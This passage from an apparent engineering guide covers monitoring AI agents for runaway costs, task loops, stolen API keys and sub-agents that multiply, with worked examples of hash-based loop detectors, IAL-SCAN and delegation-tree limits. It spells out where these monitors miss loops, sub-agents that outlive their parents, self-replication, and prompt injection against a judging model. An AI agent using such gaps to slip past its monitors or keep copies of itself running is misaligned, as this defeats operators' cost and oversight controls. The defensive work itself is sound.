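Tracking the rate of spending, in dollars per minute, reveals fast failures such as the accounting agent's long before a person could read a bill. But the rate over a single turn is too erratic to be useful. Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of one run of Sonnet 4.5 by turn. The cost of resending old text rose steadily, but the total cost per turn jumped whenever the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote up its results, all of which was ordinary work. Averaging over several minutes smooths out these jumps. Sub-agents that work in parallel also raise the rate without necessarily raising the total cost of the job, so a job that delegates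 needs its own baseline for the rate.

Slow growth can evade both measures. In the OWASP session that SC Media quotes, the cost of a turn climbs 500-fold over 100 turns, to about $0.50. If the growth is smooth, each turn costs about 6.5% more than the one before. A detector that compares each turn with the average of the previous ten always measures a 39% rise, because the average climbs along with the cost. The whole session costs only about $8, so a $40 threshold on the total doesn't catch it either. OWASP is concerned about the total over many such sessions, which reaches hundreds of dollars. The best check compares a session's spending with what healthy runs of the same task had spent by the same turn. The session's own growth doesn't shift that baseline, which already includes the normal cost of resending a longer history.

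None of these measures shows whether the runs completed their tasks. Cost per completed task is the spending on all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks completed. Suppose 1,000 runs cost $3,297 in total and 950 complete their tasks, so the cost per completed task is $3.47. Then a tool breaks, and only 700 of the next 1,000 runs complete theirs. If the failed runs spend the usual amount before stopping, the total, the spending rate and the cost per run all look normal, but the cost per completed task rises to $4.71.

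This ratio needs a sound definition of a completed task, and commits are a poor one. At JetBrains, a week with twice an engineer's usual number of commits used only about 20% more tokens, so the tokens per commit fell by 40%. Doubling the spending went with only about 10% more commits. Engineers also used agents for research, planning and data analysis, which may never lead to a commit. Agarwal and colleagues advise companies not to judge efficiency by dividing spending by commits, and that ratio would also be an unreliable alarm. "Invoices checked and accepted" is a better denominator, because each unit is roughly the same piece of work.

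### Cost against progress

Cost per completed task can be calculated only after a run ends. During a run, the closest equivalent is the amount spent since the last measurable progress. In programming, tests can measure this progress. Wu and colleagues tested every intermediate version of the agents' programs and classified each change from the previous version. A step was "improved" if more tests passed, "stuck" if some tests still failed and nothing had changed, and "churn" if some tests started to pass while others started to fail.

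A monitor could use the same idea with a spending counter that resets to zero whenever the program passes more tests than ever before. Suppose two runs have each spent $18 on a bug with 40 tests. The first passed 12 tests, then 25, then 37, and last improved $2 ago. The second reached 12 after spending $3 and hasn't improved since. The counter stands at $2 for the first run and $15 for the second. Because only a new best result resets the counter, an agent can't keep resetting it by repeatedly fixing and breaking the same three tests.

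The counter will rise during useful work that produces no test results. In the 500-bug study, Sonnet 4.5 spent about 40% of its turns setting up and exploring the code. The threshold has to be high before the first edit, or the monitor will flag agents that read the code carefully. Many jobs have no tests, so the monitor has to count something else, such as invoices checked or files converted. For an open-ended research question, there may be no reliable measure of progress.

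The same records can show how many tokens an agent wastes after it has solved the task. Gemma, a small open model from Google, typically generated 1,820 output tokens to reach its first correct Python program and another 3,628 after that. In one run it tried to speed up a program that already passed every test, broke it, and submitted a version that failed. Running the tests automatically after each edit and ending the run when they all pass would save most of these extra tokens, provided the tests cover the task.

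### Working out the cause of a spike

A spike in recorded spending doesn't always mean that an agent is out of control. The pattern of the change narrows down the cause:

| Cause | Where spending rises | What else changes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway run | One run or job | Progress stops | Cost since the last progress |
| Hard task | One run | Progress continues, perhaps slowly | Past costs of similar tasks |
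| Price change | Every run that uses one model | Nothing; token counts stay the same | The provider's price list |
| Model or prompt change | Every run of one agent version | Tokens per task shift together | Version and model fields |
| Metering fault | Every run through one component | Tokens jump, but calls and running times don't | The provider's token count |
| Stolen credentials | No known run | The provider counts more calls than the company's traces | Recent usage of each key |

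Runaway runs are hardest to distinguish from runs on hard tasks. Smékal first capped every run at 60 turns, and 112 runs hit the cap. When the cap was raised to 120, 108 of those 112 completed successfully. Judged by turn count alone, all 112 would have looked like failures. The tasks were bugs that the model could fix, so the proportion would be lower on impossible tasks, but this result is a strong argument for checking progress before stopping a long run.

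A price or model change affects many unrelated runs on the same day. At JetBrains, token use for the same number of commits was about 45% higher in weeks on a newly released model. If every cost in the lognormal example rose by 45%, the share of healthy runs above the $16 line would rise from 1.8% to 4.2%, and the hourly total would rise by almost $1,500. Many mild alerts at once are therefore more likely to come from a new model or price than from dozens of agents breaking at the same time. The usual remedy is to set a new baseline, but someone should first check that the extra spending is worth it.

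Metering faults can raise recorded costs, as when cached tokens are counted twice, or remove them from the record, as when a field is renamed. If 15% of the runs in the example started to record zero, the hourly total would drop by about $495. A monitor should have a lower limit on the fleet total as well as an upper one, since unrecorded spending is otherwise easy to mistake for savings.

AWS suggests sending alerts to different teams according to the cause of the spike. A spike in particular agents' token or tool-call counts goes to the developers, while one that appears only in general service metrics goes to the operations team. AWS also separates agent problems by the fix they may need. A rise in planning tokens may need a new prompt, while a rise in tool calls or stored memory may need cached tool results or a stricter rule about what the agent stores.

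### Stolen credentials

Theft of access to a company's models, which security researchers call LLMJacking, leaves no trace in the records of the company's agents, because they didn't make the calls. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant found in 2026 that some victims had lost more than $100,000 in a day (Markovic, 2026, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*). The nearly $1 million theft mentioned earlier involved over 500,000 model calls, which comes to about 17 calls a second, $2 a call and $2,000 a minute. The thief was supplying a service that resells stolen access for around $60 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* adds that Google expects criminals to favour LLMJacking over the older practice of cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, which uses up resources much more gradually.

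Heavy spending on a stolen API key is easy to detect if somebody monitors usage by the minute. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) cites a Reddit user who claimed that a stolen key had run up $82,314 in two days on an account that normally cost $180 a month. Nobody has verified the claim. If it is accurate, spending rose from about $6 a day to about $1,700 an hour. An alert set at ten times the normal daily amount, or $60, would have fired within about two minutes. If the billing data were a day old, the thief would have spent around $41,000 before the first figures arrived.

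Small thefts are harder to detect. One group that collected keys from public code on GitHub tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. No spending threshold will detect a request that costs a fraction of a cent. A patient thief could also stay within the normal variation in a large company's spending. Stealing $100 an hour from the example fleet would cost the company $2,400 a day but push the hourly total over the alert threshold only about 1% of the time.

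Comparing the provider's count of calls with the gateway's works better than a threshold here, because an unmatched call is suspect however cheap it was. Delays and failed requests mean the two counts never match perfectly, so a single tiny request could still be missed, but a steady $100 an hour with no matching run should be noticed.

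## Detecting task loops

Spending thresholds miss loops that cost little. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents replied to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at $5 per million. A monitor that examines an agent's steps can detect cheap loops like this one, and can catch expensive loops before the money is spent. False alarms are hard to avoid, because healthy agents also repeat steps.

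*DeLoop* (2026) gives a precise definition of the simplest kind of loop. If *a* is the tool call on a step and *o* is the result, the step has the signature

*x* = (κ(*a*), *o*),

where κ rewrites the call in a standard form so that differences in formatting don't matter. A step is a repeat if an earlier step in the run had the same signature. In one example, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid by finding unvisited servers and marking them as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found. The second and third searches returned the same coordinates as the first, so they added no information. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count as a repeat.

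Under this definition, a run counts as looping after a single repeat. That is too sensitive for an alert, since a healthy agent may well reread a file after the first reading has dropped out of its history.

### Five kinds of loop

The courier invoice job could get stuck in any of these ways:

| What repeats | Example trace |
|---|---|
| The same call | Search account 4471: nothing. |
| A cycle of several calls | Read invoice 118 ("see clause 7.2"). Read clause 7.2 ("rate as on invoice"). Read invoice 118. Read clause 7.2. |
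| Reworded attempts | Search "March deliveries 4471": nothing. Search "4471 parcels in March": nothing. Search "courier shipments 4471": nothing. |
| Two agents answering each other | The invoice agent thanks the contract agent, which offers more help. The invoice agent thanks it for the offer, and it offers again. |
| Varied activity without progress | Rewrite the script. Reread the contract. Rename the columns. Rewrite the script. Invoices checked: 12 before, 12 after. |

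Exact matching catches the first two kinds of loop. When an agent rewords its attempts, only the result repeats. The last kind may contain no repeated steps. But in the costly coding runs described earlier, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which suggests that many stuck agents leave some exact repeats.

Loops between agents are easy to overlook because each agent appears to be doing its job of answering messages. *Agents of Chaos* describes four increasingly aggressive attempts to start loops through the chat service Discord. In one of them, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. Not every attempt produced a loop, but all of them made the agents use far more computing resources than the task needed. The person who started the nine-day conversation was not the agents' owner, so an outsider could do the same to a company's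 agents. At about 280 tokens an hour, the conversation would not have stood out on a spending chart. Counting consecutive messages between agents with no human message or completed task in between would have worked better.

### Checking the program before deployment

Some loops are visible in the source code before any agent runs. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues presented IAL-SCAN, a tool that searches Python programs for "infinite agentic loops", meaning paths that can keep triggering model calls or other costly actions with no effective bound. One program it flagged was LiteRAG, an open-source project whose planner asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever the code can't parse the reply. The check has three steps:

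1. *Extract the program's facts.* IAL-SCAN parses the code and records its loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits, as well as any stored data that grows. It also adds connections that exist only through a framework, as when a developer registers a tool in one file and the framework calls it from another. In LiteRAG, the main facts are a loop that runs until parsing succeeds and a model call inside it.
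2. *Build the graph of feedback paths.* Each loop, costly action and growing store becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if the program can pass from one to the other. IAL-SCAN then looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, because a program can go round such a group repeatedly. In LiteRAG, a failed parse leads back to the model call.
3. *Test whether a bound covers each path.* An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound, since the model may never produce that output. A limit in the wrong place doesn't count either. If an outer loop keeps restarting an agent that has a ten-turn limit, the limit applies to each restart and the outer loop can still run for ever. LiteRAG had no limit on retries, time or tokens.

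A language model then reads the relevant code for each suspicious path and filters out those that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 repositories of agent projects. The scan found 340 suspicious paths in 264 projects, the model cut these to 74 findings, and human reviewers confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the 68, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14. The rest were mostly workflows that could circle back on themselves and messages that re-entered the program. In one confirmed case, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responded to each empty reply from the model by adding a message asking for real output and trying again, with no cap on attempts. The six false findings all had a working limit, but it was somewhere less obvious, such as in a counter outside the loop.

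To look for failures that IAL-SCAN had missed, Hou and colleagues also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a simpler file-by-file prompt on the 264 projects. Among the 239 extra alerts from these two methods, reviewers found seven real failures. If there were no others, IAL-SCAN's recall would be 68 out of 75, or 91%. The true figure is probably lower, because Codex found only 50 of IAL-SCAN's 68 failures and so may have missed others too. The comparison also left out the 6,285 repositories in which IAL-SCAN had found nothing suspicious.

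The language-model filter is also unreliable. Three runs on the same 340 paths kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and the main result comes from the first run. With other models, the filter kept between 41 and 54. A company that checks only its own agents can skip the filter, because the 264 projects averaged 1.3 suspicious paths each. A developer can read that many by hand, even though four in five will be harmless.

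IAL-SCAN is designed to exclude loops that can be recognised only from the meaning of the agent's actions. A program with a firm limit of 50 turns passes the check, even though its agent can use all 50 on reworded searches of a defunct account. Finding such loops requires a detector that works while the agent is running.

### Turn limits

The simplest runtime detector is a turn limit, which needs only a counter. Like OpenAI's kit, LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI all offer a version of it, as Hou and colleagues note. LangChain warns that disabling its limit may cause infinite loops.

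Some coding agents do not limit the number of turns unless the user sets a limit. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, allows unlimited turns per session by default (a setting of −1). The agent library *koda-core 0.3.2* stops its main agent after 200 iterations but sets no such limit for sub-agents. Its developers removed the sub-agent limit because they considered it unnecessary given other controls, including loop detection and the maximum length of the model's input. According to a comment in their code, the coding tools Codex and Zed have no limit for each sub-agent either.

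A limit of 200 turns prevents an endless run, but the run can still be expensive. At 2,000 new tokens a turn and $5 per million tokens, 200 turns cost $201 without caching. A much lower limit would stop useful work. Nearly all the runs that hit Smékal's 60-turn cap went on to succeed under a higher one. A reasonable compromise is to set the limit for each kind of task just above the longest successful runs and to rely on other detectors to catch loops that start early.

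### Hashing recent steps

To find exact repeats, the software computes a hash of each step and counts how often the same hash appears among the recent ones. Suppose the input to the hash is the tool name, arguments and result, and the alert fires when the same code appears three times in ten steps. Call reading invoice 118 A, and reading clause 7.2 B. With made-up four-character codes, the A-B-A-B loop looks like this:

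| Step | Call | Code | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7f3a | 1 |
| 2 | B | c21e | 1 |
| 3 | A | 7f3a | 2 |
| 4 | B | c21e | 2 |
| 5 | A | 7f3a | 3 (alert) |

A detector that counts only consecutive repeats would never fire here, because A never directly follows A.

Now suppose that every call includes the time of the request as one of its arguments. Changing a single character changes the whole hash, so the five steps get five different codes:

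| Step | Arguments | Code with the time | Code without the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 118, 09:14:02 | 51be | 7f3a |
| 2 | Clause 7.2, 09:14:06 | e09d | c21e |
| 3 | Invoice 118, 09:14:11 | 2a74 | 7f3a |
| 4 | Clause 7.2, 09:14:15 | b8c0 | c21e |
| 5 | Invoice 118, 09:14:20 | 90f6 | 7f3a |

The third column contains no repeats, so the detector raises no alert. If the software normalises the arguments by deleting the time before hashing them, the original codes return and the alert fires at step 5 again.

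A loop detector also needs to ignore irrelevant differences between results. *Tool-loop detection*, a guide to the agent program OpenClaw, explains that the program's check on shell commands ignores each command's duration, process number and session identifier. Otherwise, two identical failures would look different if one took 0.2 seconds longer.

Normalising too much can also cause false alerts. If a developer strips out every number to remove timestamps, invoice 118 looks the same as invoice 119, and an agent working through a batch of invoices would trigger the alert on the third one. Naming the fields to ignore takes longer but is safer.

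### Rules that developers use

Published detectors differ in what must match, and how many times, to count as a loop. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) hashes the tool name and arguments but not the result. Its developers added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier limits reacted to any repeated use of the same tool, even with different arguments, and took many more iterations to trigger.

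*Agent Stuck Detector*, from the documentation of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes a stricter comparison in which both the action and the result have to match. OpenHands also checks for three consecutive agent messages without user input or meaningful progress, and for repeated errors caused by an overlong history. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes a simpler rule based on consecutive calls, and *loop_detection.go*, a source file from the coding agent Crush, counts repeats within a short window. The Gemini CLI threshold comes secondhand from the comment in koda-core, whose developers copied it.

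| Detector | What has to match | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | Tool and arguments | 3 in the last 20 calls |
| Vstorm | Tool and arguments | 3 in a row in the example |
| OpenHands | Action and error | 3 |
| OpenHands | Action and result | 4 |
| OpenHands | Two alternating action-result pairs | 6 cycles |
| Gemini CLI, according to *koda-core 0.3.2* | Tool and arguments | 5 in a row |
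| *loop_detection.go* | Signature of the tool interaction | More than 5 in the last 10 steps |
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments; also the result before blocking | Warning at 10, block at 20, over the last 30 calls |

Small details in these rules can determine whether they detect a loop. Crush's rule requires more than five occurrences of the same step in a window of ten. An A-B-A-B loop contains exactly five of each step, so the rule never detects it, however long it runs. Lowering the limit by one would fix that.

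OpenHands' loop detector compares the model's stated reasoning as well as its actions, so it may miss a loop in which the model repeats the same call but explains it differently each time. The detector also checks only what has happened since the last user message. That makes sense when a person is giving new instructions, but when two agents converse, software may deliver each agent's message to the other as a user message, which would restart the count with every reply.

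*Doom loop detection*, from OpenRouter, a company that relays calls to many models, defines a repeat more carefully. Five identical calls sent at once count as one, because the model hadn't yet seen the result when it sent them. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, so the rule can catch an agent that alternates between two tools. However, an agent that alternates between two hopeless queries in the same search tool would keep resetting the count, because the arguments change each time.

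OpenClaw's main detector is off by default, and its documentation recommends it chiefly for smaller models, since the strongest ones rarely need it. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes a genetics program that runs on an open model, offers some support for this. The model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished, and a built-in prompt to write a summary stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Stronger models presumably still get stuck, but in more varied ways that hashes are less likely to catch.

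OpenClaw leaves one check on by default. When the history gets too long for the model, the software summarises it and tries again, and the agent may then go straight back to what it was doing. A guard watches the next three calls for identical tools, arguments and results, and stops the run if all three match. A low threshold is reasonable here because the agent has already filled the space available for its history once.

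### Searching for cycles

Counting codes becomes less effective as the cycle gets longer. With a threshold of three occurrences of the same code in ten steps, a four-step cycle triggers an alert on step 9, when the first code appears for the third time. A five-step cycle never triggers one, because each code appears only twice in any ten consecutive steps.

A cycle search compares whole sequences instead. For every length *p*, the software checks whether the last three consecutive blocks of *p* codes are identical. A loop of five calls triggers the alert after three rounds, or 15 steps. With a history of 30 steps, the software tries lengths from one to ten, which takes at most 110 comparisons of short codes per step. This is a negligible amount of computation compared with a model call.

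The cycle search only finds sequences that repeat exactly, though. If the agent reads invoice 118 and clause 7.2 but does something different each time before returning to them, the search finds nothing. Counting still shows that the agent read invoice 118 three times in seven steps. It makes sense to run both checks, since they use the same codes.

### Comparing text

Both methods still miss reworded attempts. *loopkill*, a small program that watches an agent's terminal output, is designed to tolerate such misses to keep false alarms rare.

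A text-similarity check looks for near matches. One simple measure divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose the agent's first search is "courier deliveries account 4471 March". Three possible next searches score as follows:

| Next search | Shared words | Different words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March deliveries for account 4471" | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
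| "parcels shipped last month customer 4471" | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| "courier deliveries account 4471 April" | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

The first two are rewordings of the same search, but the measure detects only the first. The third is for a different month and may be useful, yet it scores as high as the first. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, would probably identify the second search as a rewording. But they would also place March and April close together, so they wouldn't distinguish the third search from a repeat.

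Tool results are often better evidence of a loop than the queries. If a search tool has returned an empty list ten times in a row, the agent is probably stuck, however it words the search. A monitor needs only a hash of each result to count identical results for each tool, regardless of the arguments. This check should apply only to tools that fetch information, because a tool that saves files will return "done" every time it works.

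Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported false alarms from loop detection. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, a user describes runs that stopped with an error even though the agent was making progress. The model wrote similar reasoning before different tool calls, which suggests that the detector gave too much weight to the text and too little to the actions.

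A related check looks for phrases that a model sometimes repeats over and over within a single reply. Gemini CLI (Google, 2025) cuts the text into chunks of equal size, hashes each one, and reports a loop when the same chunk keeps recurring, on average no more than five chunk lengths apart. The check does not run inside blocks of code, which are naturally repetitive. According to *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, Cursor's version cut off a valid internet address written in binary, apparently because it contained a long run of zeros.

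### Measuring progress

A progress measure tracks whether the job has moved forward, whatever the agent is doing. It is the only way to catch varied but unproductive activity without much computation. The spending counter described earlier, which resets when a program passes more tests than ever before, works as a loop detector if it counts turns instead of dollars. In the *DeLoop* example, the number of servers marked as visited would serve the same purpose, since it stayed the same through all three searches.

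The detector needs only a counter, but measuring progress can be slow. If a full set of tests takes ten minutes, running it after every turn would delay the agent far more than an occasional loop would. Counting completed invoices, by contrast, takes almost no time. If a job has nothing suitable to count, the monitor has to fall back on a time limit or a model's judgement.

### Asking a model

A second model can read the recent steps and decide whether the agent is making progress. In principle, this catches all five kinds of loop, but it is the most expensive detector and can make mistakes.

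Gemini CLI uses a language model to check for loops at intervals, after running checks that take less compute. In early 2026, this check was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding the same header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced the problem to several causes. The model was given only the recent turns, without the user's request, so it couldn't tell a requested batch of edits from a loop. Its instructions used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times". They also didn't require it to compare the arguments of tool calls, so it could count edits to ten different files as ten repeats.

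The revised version includes the user's request and an instruction for the model to compare file names, line numbers and content. It runs the first check at turn 40 instead of turn 30, then repeats it every ten turns by default instead of every three. At the default interval, a 100-turn run has 7 checks instead of 24. If each check sends 20 turns of 2,000 tokens, the cost at $5 per million tokens falls from $4.80 to $1.40.

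Later checks give a loop more time to run. With the same turn size and price, an agent that gets stuck on its second turn has cost $4.65 by turn 30 and $8.20 by turn 40. A run of fewer than 40 turns never gets a check. Since hashes catch exact repeats much sooner, the delay mainly affects reworded attempts and varied activity.

Adding the user's request also creates a security risk, because the request could contain instructions aimed at the judging model. An automated review of the change flagged this risk, and the developers responded by clearly separating the request from their own instructions, which reduces the risk but probably doesn't remove it. Text that an agent has fetched from a website could pose the same risk if the judging model reads it.

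### Repetition that is part of the job

Every detector has to cope with three common kinds of healthy repetition. An agent may poll a slow job, which means checking every so often whether it has finished. It may page through a long list of results, or it may edit a program and rerun the tests until they pass. The outcomes below follow from how the detectors work, and nobody has measured them side by side:

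| Detector | Polling | Paging | Editing and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | False alarm on slow jobs | False alarm on long lists | False alarm on hard bugs |
| Hash of the call | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm, unless only consecutive repeats count |
| Hash of the call and result | False alarm while the status stays the same | No alarm | No alarm while the test results change |
| Cycle search | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm, because the edits differ |
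| Text similarity | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm if the edits are similar |
| Progress measure | False alarm unless waiting is exempt | No alarm if it counts pages | No alarm while more tests pass |
| Model as judge | Depends on whether it knows the task | Depends on whether it compares page numbers | Depends on whether it sees the test results |

Polling causes the most trouble because it looks like the simplest kind of loop. *DeLoop*'s definition would count the second "still running" as a repeat that adds no information, although it confirms that the job hasn't finished. With one check a minute, a rule that allows four identical results would stop the agent after a few minutes, and OpenClaw's limit of 20 would stop it after about 20 minutes. Doubling the wait after each check greatly reduces the number of checks. Seven checks, the first made immediately and the rest after waits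 of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, cover just over an hour. A better solution is a tool that waits for the job and returns only when it finishes or a time limit expires, so the agent makes one call and there are no repeats to flag.

OpenClaw has a separate detector for known polling tools, which looks for checks with no change of state. OpenClaw also counts repeats separately for each run where it can. If it counted them across runs, an agent that starts every hour to check a mailbox would look stuck by the evening because of its identical calls.

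Paging is easier because the page number changes with every call, but it can still hide a real failure. If a server ignores the page number and returns the first page every time, the agent will keep requesting the next page indefinitely. A hash of the call and result together doesn't detect this because the calls differ, but a count of identical results detects it on the third page. IAL-SCAN wouldn't help because it filters out paging loops as harmless.

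The edit-and-test cycle is the most important case for coding agents. One user in the Cursor forum thread *Too aggressive loop detection* describes a setup designed for repeated testing, which reloads the code after every change so that the agent can test it again straight away. According to the thread, Cursor's team was working on distinguishing infinite loops from normal retries, especially in browser tests.

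According to the comment in koda-core, a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers its rule because other calls separate the identical ones. This is correct, but the rule also misses every A-B-A-B loop for the same reason. The terminal agent's rule could instead flag normal work as a loop, because it hashes the call without the result. Three runs of the same test command within 20 calls could trigger it, even if each run passes more tests than the last.

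Including the test results in the hash solves only part of this problem. Test programs usually print how long they took, so raw results almost never match. Once the software removes the time, three edits in a row that leave the same test failing produce identical results and trigger a threshold of three, even though three failed attempts at a difficult bug are quite normal.

A monitor can avoid this by adding a hash of the project's files to each step's signature. The count then rises when the agent reruns a test without changing the code, but not when it has made a new edit since the last run. The count also rises when the agent repeatedly makes and undoes the same edit, because the files keep returning to the same two states. An agent that makes a new but useless edit every time still escapes this check, and only the number of passing tests would show that it is stuck.

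## Detecting recursive delegation and multiplying agents

A stuck agent that can start sub-agents may delegate the task instead of retrying it. Each sub-agent begins with a fresh history, so a loop detector may find no repeats within any one run, and each run may stay well below its spending threshold. To catch this failure, a monitor has to track how many agents there are and which agent started which.

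Delegation, coordination and self-replication are easy to confuse, because all three can put more agents to work on something than anyone intended:

- In delegation, an agent starts a sub-agent to do part of its task. The sub-agent has a parent, so the trace should show where it came from.
- In coordination, agents that are already running exchange information or divide up work. No new agent has to start, and the agents may have no common parent.
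- In self-replication, an agent sets up a working copy of itself that can keep running after the original stops.

### Measuring the tree

With a parent identifier on every run, software can rebuild the delegation tree while the job is running. In the courier invoice job, the root started sub-agents A and B, and B started C, so the depth is 2 and the largest fan-out is also 2. Six measures cover most of what can go wrong in a tree:

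| Measure | Definition | Healthy reason for a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Delegation steps from the root to the deepest agent | A job with several stages |
| Fan-out | Sub-agents that one agent starts | One sub-agent for each invoice in a batch |
| Live agents | Agents that have started but not finished | Many independent pieces of work |
| Start rate | New agents per minute | A burst when the root hands out the work |
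| Orphans | Agents still running after their parent has ended | Background work meant to outlast the parent |
| Ancestor matches | Agents whose task matches that of an agent above them | A long list split into shorter ones |

Depth and fan-out multiply each other. If every agent starts *f* sub-agents, down to a depth of *d*, the tree holds

1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*^*d* = (*f*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*f* − 1)

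agents. A fan-out of 3 and a depth of 5 give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 364 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

At 50 cents an agent, the tree of 364 costs $182, although no single run looks expensive. Two thirds of the agents are on the bottom level, so a depth limit of 4 would reduce the total to 121 agents. A fan-out of 10 is unremarkable when the sub-agents don't delegate further, but two more levels of the same fan-out bring the job to over a thousand agents. A monitor should therefore check fan-out and depth together.

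Suppose each agent takes two minutes to start its three sub-agents. The tree holds 40 agents after six minutes and 364 after ten, so an operator alerted at 40 has four minutes to act before there are 364. The rate at which new agents start helps distinguish this tree from a healthy one. A healthy root agent usually hands out most of its work early, so the number of new agents peaks and then falls. Here it triples every two minutes, from 3 to 9 to 27, so several rises in a row are more suspicious than one large burst.

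Sub-agents become orphans when their parent crashes or reaches its turn limit. If B stops while C is still searching the courier's website, C may carry on for an hour and produce a result nobody will read. A grace period of a few minutes avoids alerts about sub-agents that are just finishing. If a developer wants an agent to outlast its parent, the simplest solution is to label the agent as a background task when it starts.

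### When a task comes back round

Delegation is circular when an agent's descendant receives the same task as the agent. Suppose agent B is comparing invoices with delivery records and starts agent C to find the missing parcels. C finds nothing on the courier's website, so it starts agent D to compare the invoices with the delivery records. D now has B's task, and will probably find the same parcels missing and start another agent to look for them.

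B and D have the same task, but C's is different, so a monitor that compares each agent only with its parent will never find a match. It has to compare the new task with those of all the agents above it. At depth 5 that means five comparisons, which take very little compute if the software compares hashes. But models tend to reword a task when they pass it on, so hashes will miss many matches. Comparing the meaning of the texts finds more of them, but it can mistake a task about March for the same task about April, as it can with repeated searches.

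A matching task can be harmless if the amount of work shrinks with each delegation. An agent with 100 invoices to check might split them into two lists of 50 and start a sub-agent for each, with the same instructions. If every sub-agent does the same until each list holds one invoice, the tree stops growing at 199 agents, which is wasteful but not endless. A monitor that records both the instructions and the number of invoices can allow this tree and still flag D, whose list is as long as B's was.

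Two sub-agents of the same parent may also have identical tasks. This isn't circular delegation, and developers sometimes do it on purpose to compare the answers.

### The growth test

Real agents don't all start the same number of sub-agents. Let *m* be the average number that each agent starts. The root is expected to start *m* agents, those agents *m*² between them, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the root, is

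1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*).

At *m* = 0.8, the average job has 5 agents. This average rises steeply as *m* approaches 1, reaching 10 at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A new prompt that raised *m* from 0.8 to 0.95 would quadruple the number of agents in the average job, even though each agent would delegate only slightly more.

At *m* = 1, each generation is expected to be as large as the one before, so the expected total is infinite. Above 1, the generations are expected to grow. With *m* = 1.2, the expected total is about 32 agents after ten generations of sub-agents and 225 after twenty. Some of these trees still die out early because the first few agents happen not to delegate, so a few short jobs don't prove that *m* is below 1. In practice every tree ends, if only because it hits a limit or runs out of money, and the growth test estimates whether it would have ended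 without those constraints.

A good estimate of *m* divides the number of sub-agents started by the number of agents that have had time to delegate. Six minutes into the earlier example, the tree has 40 agents, but 27 of them have only just started. The other 13 have started 39 agents between them, so the right estimate is 39/13, or 3. Dividing by all 40 agents would give 0.975. For a single tree, that ratio is useless because every agent except the root has exactly one parent, so a tree of *N* agents always gives (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is below 1 no matter how fast the tree is growing.

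The average should therefore include only agents old enough to have done their delegating. If 95% of delegation happens within five minutes of an agent's start, the monitor should count all agents that started at least five minutes ago, whether or not they have finished, and leave out all younger ones. If it left out only the younger agents that are still running, the estimate would be too low, because agents that finished within a minute or two would stay in the average and these rarely delegate.

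Waiting for agents to reach a cut-off age delays detection. With a five-minute cut-off, the estimate at minute ten of the example would use only 13 of the 364 agents that existed by then. The estimate can include younger agents at a lower weight. If half of all delegation happens in an agent's first two minutes, a two-minute-old agent can count as half an agent.

The test is also unreliable when the average covers few agents. Suppose the true value of *m* is 0.8 and agents delegate randomly and independently. With 20 agents in the average, the estimate is 1 or more about 19% of the time. With 200 agents, this happens about 0.1% of the time.

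The root agent should have its own average number of sub-agents, because delegating work is often most of its job. If the root starts *r* sub-agents and every agent below it starts *m* on average, the expected total is 1 + *r*/(1 − *m*). For a root that starts ten sub-agents, the expected total is 13.5 agents when *m* is 0.2. If *m* rises to 0.8, the total rises to 51, even though the root still starts only ten.

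The growth test therefore works better on one kind of agent across hundreds of jobs, for example after a change of model or prompt, than on a single job. For a single job, a plain limit on the number of agents is faster and harder to get wrong.

### Limits on sub-agents

The agent project OpenParallax lets ten sub-agents run at once by default and stops any that runs for more than 15 minutes. These settings limit how many sub-agents are running at any moment, but not how many a job can start over time, although OpenParallax's *resource limiting* describes them as together bounding both the breadth and the depth of delegation. If each sub-agent finishes in a minute, a job can run 600 an hour without exceeding the limit of ten at once.

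A limit of ten live agents also limits a delegation chain to ten levels if every parent stays live while it waits for its sub-agent's result. If parents instead hand over their work and end, the chain can continue indefinitely with only one or two agents live at any moment.

A limit on live agents can also stall a job. If ten sub-agents each wait for a helper that can't start until one of them finishes, none of them makes progress before the time limit stops them. It's better to refuse requests over the limit with an error message, so that the sub-agents can do the work themselves.

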